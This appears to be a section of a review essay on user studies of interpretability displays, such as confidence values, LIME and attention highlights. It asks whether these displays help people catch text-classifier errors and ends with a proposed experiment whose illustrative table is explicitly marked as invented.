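Nobody seems to have replicated the study. The closest comparison is *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023), in which 30 people judged whether medical articles belonged to a predicted topic. Half of the predictions were wrong. Each person judged 12 articles with a plain interface and another 12 with one that showed the classifier's confidence and highlighted influential sentences. Qu and colleagues used a simpler classifier based on the words in each article, and chose the highlights by applying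 it to one sentence at a time instead of using attention.

With the extra information, people's average confidence in their answers rose from 3.70 to 5.17 on a seven-point scale, and their rating of how understandable the predictions were rose from 3.28 to 5.33. But their accuracy rose only from 60.0% to 63.1%, which was not statistically significant, and they took about 15 seconds longer per article. Qu and colleagues showed both features together, so it is unclear which one made people more confident.

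Judging by the interviews, one reason may be that some people read a confidence value near 50% as "somewhat confident", when it meant that the classifier was very unsure. Two said they avoided the highlighted sentences when the confidence value was low, although Qu and colleagues point out that a sentence can still be the most relevant part of an article in a borderline case. The medical experts in the 2025 study may have had a better understanding of the probabilities they saw, but a usefulness rating wouldn't reveal such a misreading.

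The medical study would have tested reliance directly with a small change, which is to hide the probability until the expert had chosen a label, then show it and allow a change. Researchers could then count how often experts corrected a mistake after seeing the probability and how often they abandoned a correct label. Regardless of how they rate the tool, an expert who makes 12 corrections and 2 new mistakes is using the probability well, while one who makes 12 of each gains nothing from it.

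## Whether highlighted words help people catch a classifier's errors

The medical experts rated how useful they found highlighted words, but people can like a display and still accept a wrong prediction. Someone who uses a tool on film reviews might enjoy the shading, learn to predict the classifier's output, label more reviews correctly, or notice when a particular "negative" is wrong, but none of these guarantees the others. For example, a user who learns that the classifier labels every review containing "short" as negative can predict those labels, but still has to read each review to see whether its label is wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) makes a similar distinction between predicting a model's behaviour and judging whether its answer is correct.

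Most of the larger experiments date from 2020 to 2022, and only one used attention. *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020) measured whether highlights help people label reviews correctly. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) asked people to predict a classifier's output. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) compared people's decisions when the classifier was right and when it was wrong. Schuff and colleagues tested how people interpret the shading itself.

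| Study | Participants | Task | Source of highlights | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | 480 crowdworkers in the experiment with attention | Tell genuine hotel reviews from invented ones | A linear model, LIME on BERT, or BERT's attention | Each other |
| Hase and Bansal | 32 students | Predict a classifier's output | LIME and four other methods, not attention | The same examples without explanations |
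| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 crowdworkers | Judge beer and book reviews, answer law-school test questions | LIME on RoBERTa or a researcher's choice, not attention | Predicted answer and confidence only |
| Schuff and colleagues | 50, 25 and 60 people | Rate a word's importance to the model | Random numbers or integrated gradients, not attention | Bars and adjusted colours |

### Attention highlights and fake hotel reviews

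Lai and colleagues used 800 genuine hotel reviews and 800 that crowdworkers had written about imaginary stays. A linear classifier classified 86.3% of the test reviews correctly, and a fine-tuned BERT got 90.9% right. Each participant labelled 20 reviews, with the ten highest-scoring words highlighted but no predicted label. Half the participants first worked through ten training examples.

Lai and colleagues made the attention highlights by averaging the first token's weights over the 12 heads of BERT's final layer. These weights are the classification row, which is the right one to display, but people were still least accurate with attention highlights. They did better with LIME on BERT and best with the linear model, where their accuracy reached about 70% after training. All differences between the three methods were statistically significant.

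Attention's poor result may not be mainly due to the words highlighted. The linear model and LIME both show which class a word supports, so their highlights were green for words that suggested a genuine review and red for words that suggested a fake one. Attention weights don't show this, so their highlights couldn't use the two colours this way.

In an earlier experiment in the same paper, people did not do significantly better with the linear model's words highlighted in a single colour than with no highlights (p = 0.67). With the same kind of highlights in red and green, accuracy rose from about 60% to about 70%. Colouring the words chosen by attention according to their LIME scores would have shown whether the words themselves were worse or the highlights only lacked a second colour.

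The two colours also partly reveal the classifier's answer. A linear model adds up its word weights, so if a review has a lot of dark red, the model probably labels it as fake. People can improve their accuracy by following the colours, without understanding why "Chicago" suggests a fake review. This may be why adding the predicted label to the coloured words made no significant difference.

People can become more accurate by following the classifier without catching its errors. In Bansal and colleagues' summary of this work, people were 54.6% accurate alone and 74.0% accurate with help, while the classifier alone was 86.3% accurate, so participants would have done better on average by copying it every time. Only 26 of the 320 people who had red and green highlights in the earlier experiment beat the classifier on their 20 reviews, and some of them may have done so by luck.

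### Predicting the classifier's output

In Hase and Bansal's study, students read 16 film-review excerpts with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for new excerpts. They then studied the first 16 again, with explanations, and predicted the output for the new ones a second time. The classifier was wrong on half of the excerpts, so a student who gave the correct sentiment every time would score only 50%. In a second test, students predicted the classifier's output after a program had changed some words in a review.

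Across both tests, students' accuracy on text averaged 62.7% before they saw explanations. LIME raised this by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from about −8.6 to +10.6. The largest gain, 3.8 points, came from combining several methods, and it wasn't statistically significant either. LIME did help with tabular data about people's incomes and backgrounds, raising accuracy by 11.3 points. The tests could therefore detect a large improvement but were too small to rule out a moderate one on text.

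Highlights can fail to help people catch a classifier's errors. In one example, the classifier labelled a review positive, then switched to negative when the program changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid". LIME had listed all three original words among its top five, but with weights so small that the change in prediction looked unlikely. Only 7 of the 13 responses people gave after seeing explanations were correct. A tool that made the highest-scoring word dark in every text would also hide how small the weights were.

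The students' opinions were a poor guide to what helped them. LIME had the highest average rating on text, 4.78 out of 7, despite a gain of only one point. Hase and Bansal also checked whether students made better predictions after explanations they rated highly. They estimated that rating an explanation 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, so there may be no relationship.

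Lai and colleagues found a similar mismatch between how useful people considered a tutorial and whether it improved their accuracy. The most popular tutorial combined written guidelines with selected examples, and 90% of the people who took it found it useful. But it did not clearly improve accuracy over no training (p = 0.10). A tutorial with ten random examples did, although significantly fewer people found it useful.

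People don't always like highlights, either. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), most participants judged word highlighting negatively as an explanation for fake-review detection, though a few valued it for quick reading. One wanted a short note beside the highlights on why they were relevant. All 12 people who saw example-based tutorials in Lai and colleagues' interviews had a similar complaint. People would probably have the same complaint about attention highlights, which also don't explain why the highlighted words are relevant.

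### Accepting wrong predictions

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate, so that each could correct some of the other's mistakes. For the beer and book reviews, they used RoBERTa, a transformer similar to BERT. Each person labelled 50 reviews, of which the classifier got 42 right. About 100 people took part in each condition. Everyone who had the classifier's help saw its predicted class and calibrated probability, and some also saw highlighted words.

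On beer reviews, people averaged 82% accuracy alone, 89% when shown the predicted class and its probability, and 88% when LIME also highlighted words for the predicted class. Adding the highlights made no significant difference to overall accuracy on beer reviews (p = 0.24) or book reviews (p = 0.22).

The average combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews, highlights made people more accurate when the classifier was right and less accurate when it was wrong. A pilot study with 150 people and a simpler classifier had found the same. On book reviews, however, people who saw highlights did 5% better on the classifier's mistakes than those who saw only its confidence. Explanations had the same effects on law-school questions as on beer reviews, but they were written arguments instead of highlighted words. Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations make people more likely to accept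 a recommendation whether or not it is correct. Their evidence for highlighted words is more mixed, because the beer and book results differ.

They suggest that the book reviews differed because most of the classifier's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy. Participants may have noticed these mistakes and learned to rely on the classifier less. They could learn this quickly because the interface told them after every review whether they had been right. Someone who uses a tool on unlabelled texts gets no such feedback, so over-reliance could well be worse in practice.

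Also highlighting evidence against the prediction may help people catch errors. In the pilot study, people relied less on wrong predictions when the display also highlighted words for the other class. Attention weights alone aren't enough to produce such a display.

The main experiment tried a refined version that highlighted words for both classes only when the classifier's probability was below about 0.89. People agreed less often with the uncertain predictions, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because most of those predictions were correct. Of the 50 predictions, 25 fell below the threshold and 18 of those were correct, so general doubt about them would lead people to reject many right answers. The other seven were wrong, and they made up all but one of the classifier's eight mistakes. People could therefore already tell from the probability where most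 of the mistakes were, and highlights would be useful only if they helped people distinguish the seven wrong predictions from the 18 correct ones.

In one experimental condition, a researcher picked a short, convincing phrase to highlight for each class, regardless of how the classifier had reached its answer. On beer reviews, 70% of the people who saw these phrases found the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the classifier's prediction and confidence. But the people who saw the phrases were not significantly more accurate than those who saw LIME's highlights.

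More recent work on language models also found over-reliance. In *HoT* (2025), people checked answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with or without highlights on the supporting facts (the highlights weren't attention weights). With highlights, people took nearly 25% less time and judged correct answers more accurately, but they judged incorrect answers less accurately. Developers who measured only speed or average accuracy could easily miss the drop on incorrect answers.

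Making people more cautious may not improve their ability to rely on a model at the right times. According to *Justified or Just Convincing?*, measures such as making people think before they accept an answer have reduced over-reliance without improving this ability.

### Misreading the shading

Highlights might also fail because people misread the scores. Schuff and colleagues found that word length affected how people interpreted coloured shading in all three of their experiments. One used random shading on English reviews, another random shading on German sentences for a fact-checking task, and the third integrated gradients, a saliency method. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced the effect on Wikipedia texts, with both random and SHAP scores. None of these scores came from attention, but the distortion depends on how the words look,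 so attention displays very likely have it too.

In the experiment with random shading on English reviews, people also rated strongly positive or negative words as more important to the model than their shading justified. They seem to have partly rated how much the words mattered to them, which is easier to judge. This could seriously hinder them in catching errors. If the classifier relied on "short" in the film review, the user would need to notice that "short" was darker than "boring", but might see "boring" as the important word anyway. The effect did not reappear with integrated gradients, so it is less certain than the effect of word length.

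Schuff and colleagues tested two remedies. Bars mainly corrected for word length. For the other remedy, they used the first experiment's data to predict which words people would misjudge, then made those words lighter or darker. Adjusting the colours removed the drift in ratings over the session but produced a new distortion related to word length. Participants rated words and never judged whether a prediction was correct, so it is unclear whether either remedy would help people catch mistakes.

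### Learning how a transformer works

A tool can also teach people about transformers without helping them judge a prediction. Transformer Explainer runs GPT-2 in the browser and shows how its attention and next-token probabilities change when the user edits the text. In *Transformer Explainer*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) assigned 90 people with little knowledge of generative AI to study the tool, a blog post or a video for up to 45 minutes. Everyone then took the same seven-question quiz.

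People who used the tool answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, significantly more than either of the other groups (p = 0.021 for both). On the attention questions alone, their advantage fell just short of significance (p = 0.056). The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the tool's users did but scored lower on the quiz, so self-ratings would again have been a misleading measure of how well a display worked.

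The questions included what queries, keys and values do and why a transformer has several heads. A person could answer all seven and still be unable to tell whether a classifier had mislabelled a review. Knowing the answers might help indirectly by making people more careful about what they infer from attention weights. But the tool puts less emphasis on the parts of a transformer that give the most reason for caution. It shows residual connections only as lines with short explanations, because the instructors Cho and colleagues consulted thought such details could overwhelm beginners.

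### An experiment that would test attention directly

None of these experiments measured whether attention highlights help people reject wrong predictions. The SAVIS comparison came closest, but it did not define "error". A direct test would show everyone the same reviews, including some the classifier had mislabelled, and vary only the display. One group would see the class probabilities alone. A second would also see the classifier's attention weights, and a third would see those weights shuffled among the words.

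*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) uses a related design that varies how correct the explanations are. It uses artificial time series instead of text, and measures whether people can predict the model's output.

For the attention test, the classifier could be a BERT-style model that is about as accurate as people on the task. The display would use the last layer's attention from the classification token. Each person might label 48 reviews, including 12 that the classifier got wrong. An even split between correct and wrong predictions would provide more data on mistakes but would also lead people to distrust the classifier. The classifier should have given its wrong answer a high probability in half of the 12 mistakes, because otherwise people could spot most of them from the probability alone. Participants should get no feedback until the end.

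If shuffling the attention weights moves the darkest shade to "the", people may notice that the display makes no sense and ignore it. Swapping weights only between similar words, such as two adjectives, would produce a more believable display. If people still caught more errors with the real weights, the advantage would have to come from which of the similar words were darker.

The main result would be how often people accept correct predictions and how often they reject wrong ones, reported separately. The table shows invented results in which overall accuracy is the same for every display.

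| Display | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities alone | 92% | 60% | 84% |
| With real attention | 96% | 48% | 84% |
| With shuffled attention | 95% | 51% | 84% |

With these numbers, highlights would make people accept more predictions, both correct and wrong, and it would hardly matter which words were shaded dark. If people rejected more wrong predictions with real attention than with either of the other displays, and accepted as many correct ones, attention would be helping them catch errors. If real and shuffled attention helped equally, it would probably be because any shading makes people read more carefully.

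The same participants could rate how useful the display was and then, with the display hidden, predict the classifier's output for a few edited reviews. Researchers could then check whether the people who found the highlights useful, or who predicted the output well, also caught the classifier's mistakes.

The experiment would need far more people than most tests of attention tools have had. Suppose each person sees 12 wrong predictions and people reject 60% of them on average, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points between people. About 64 people per group would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two displays. Three groups would require 192 people, almost ten times as many as in the SAVIS comparison. Detecting a 5-point difference would take about 255 people per group.
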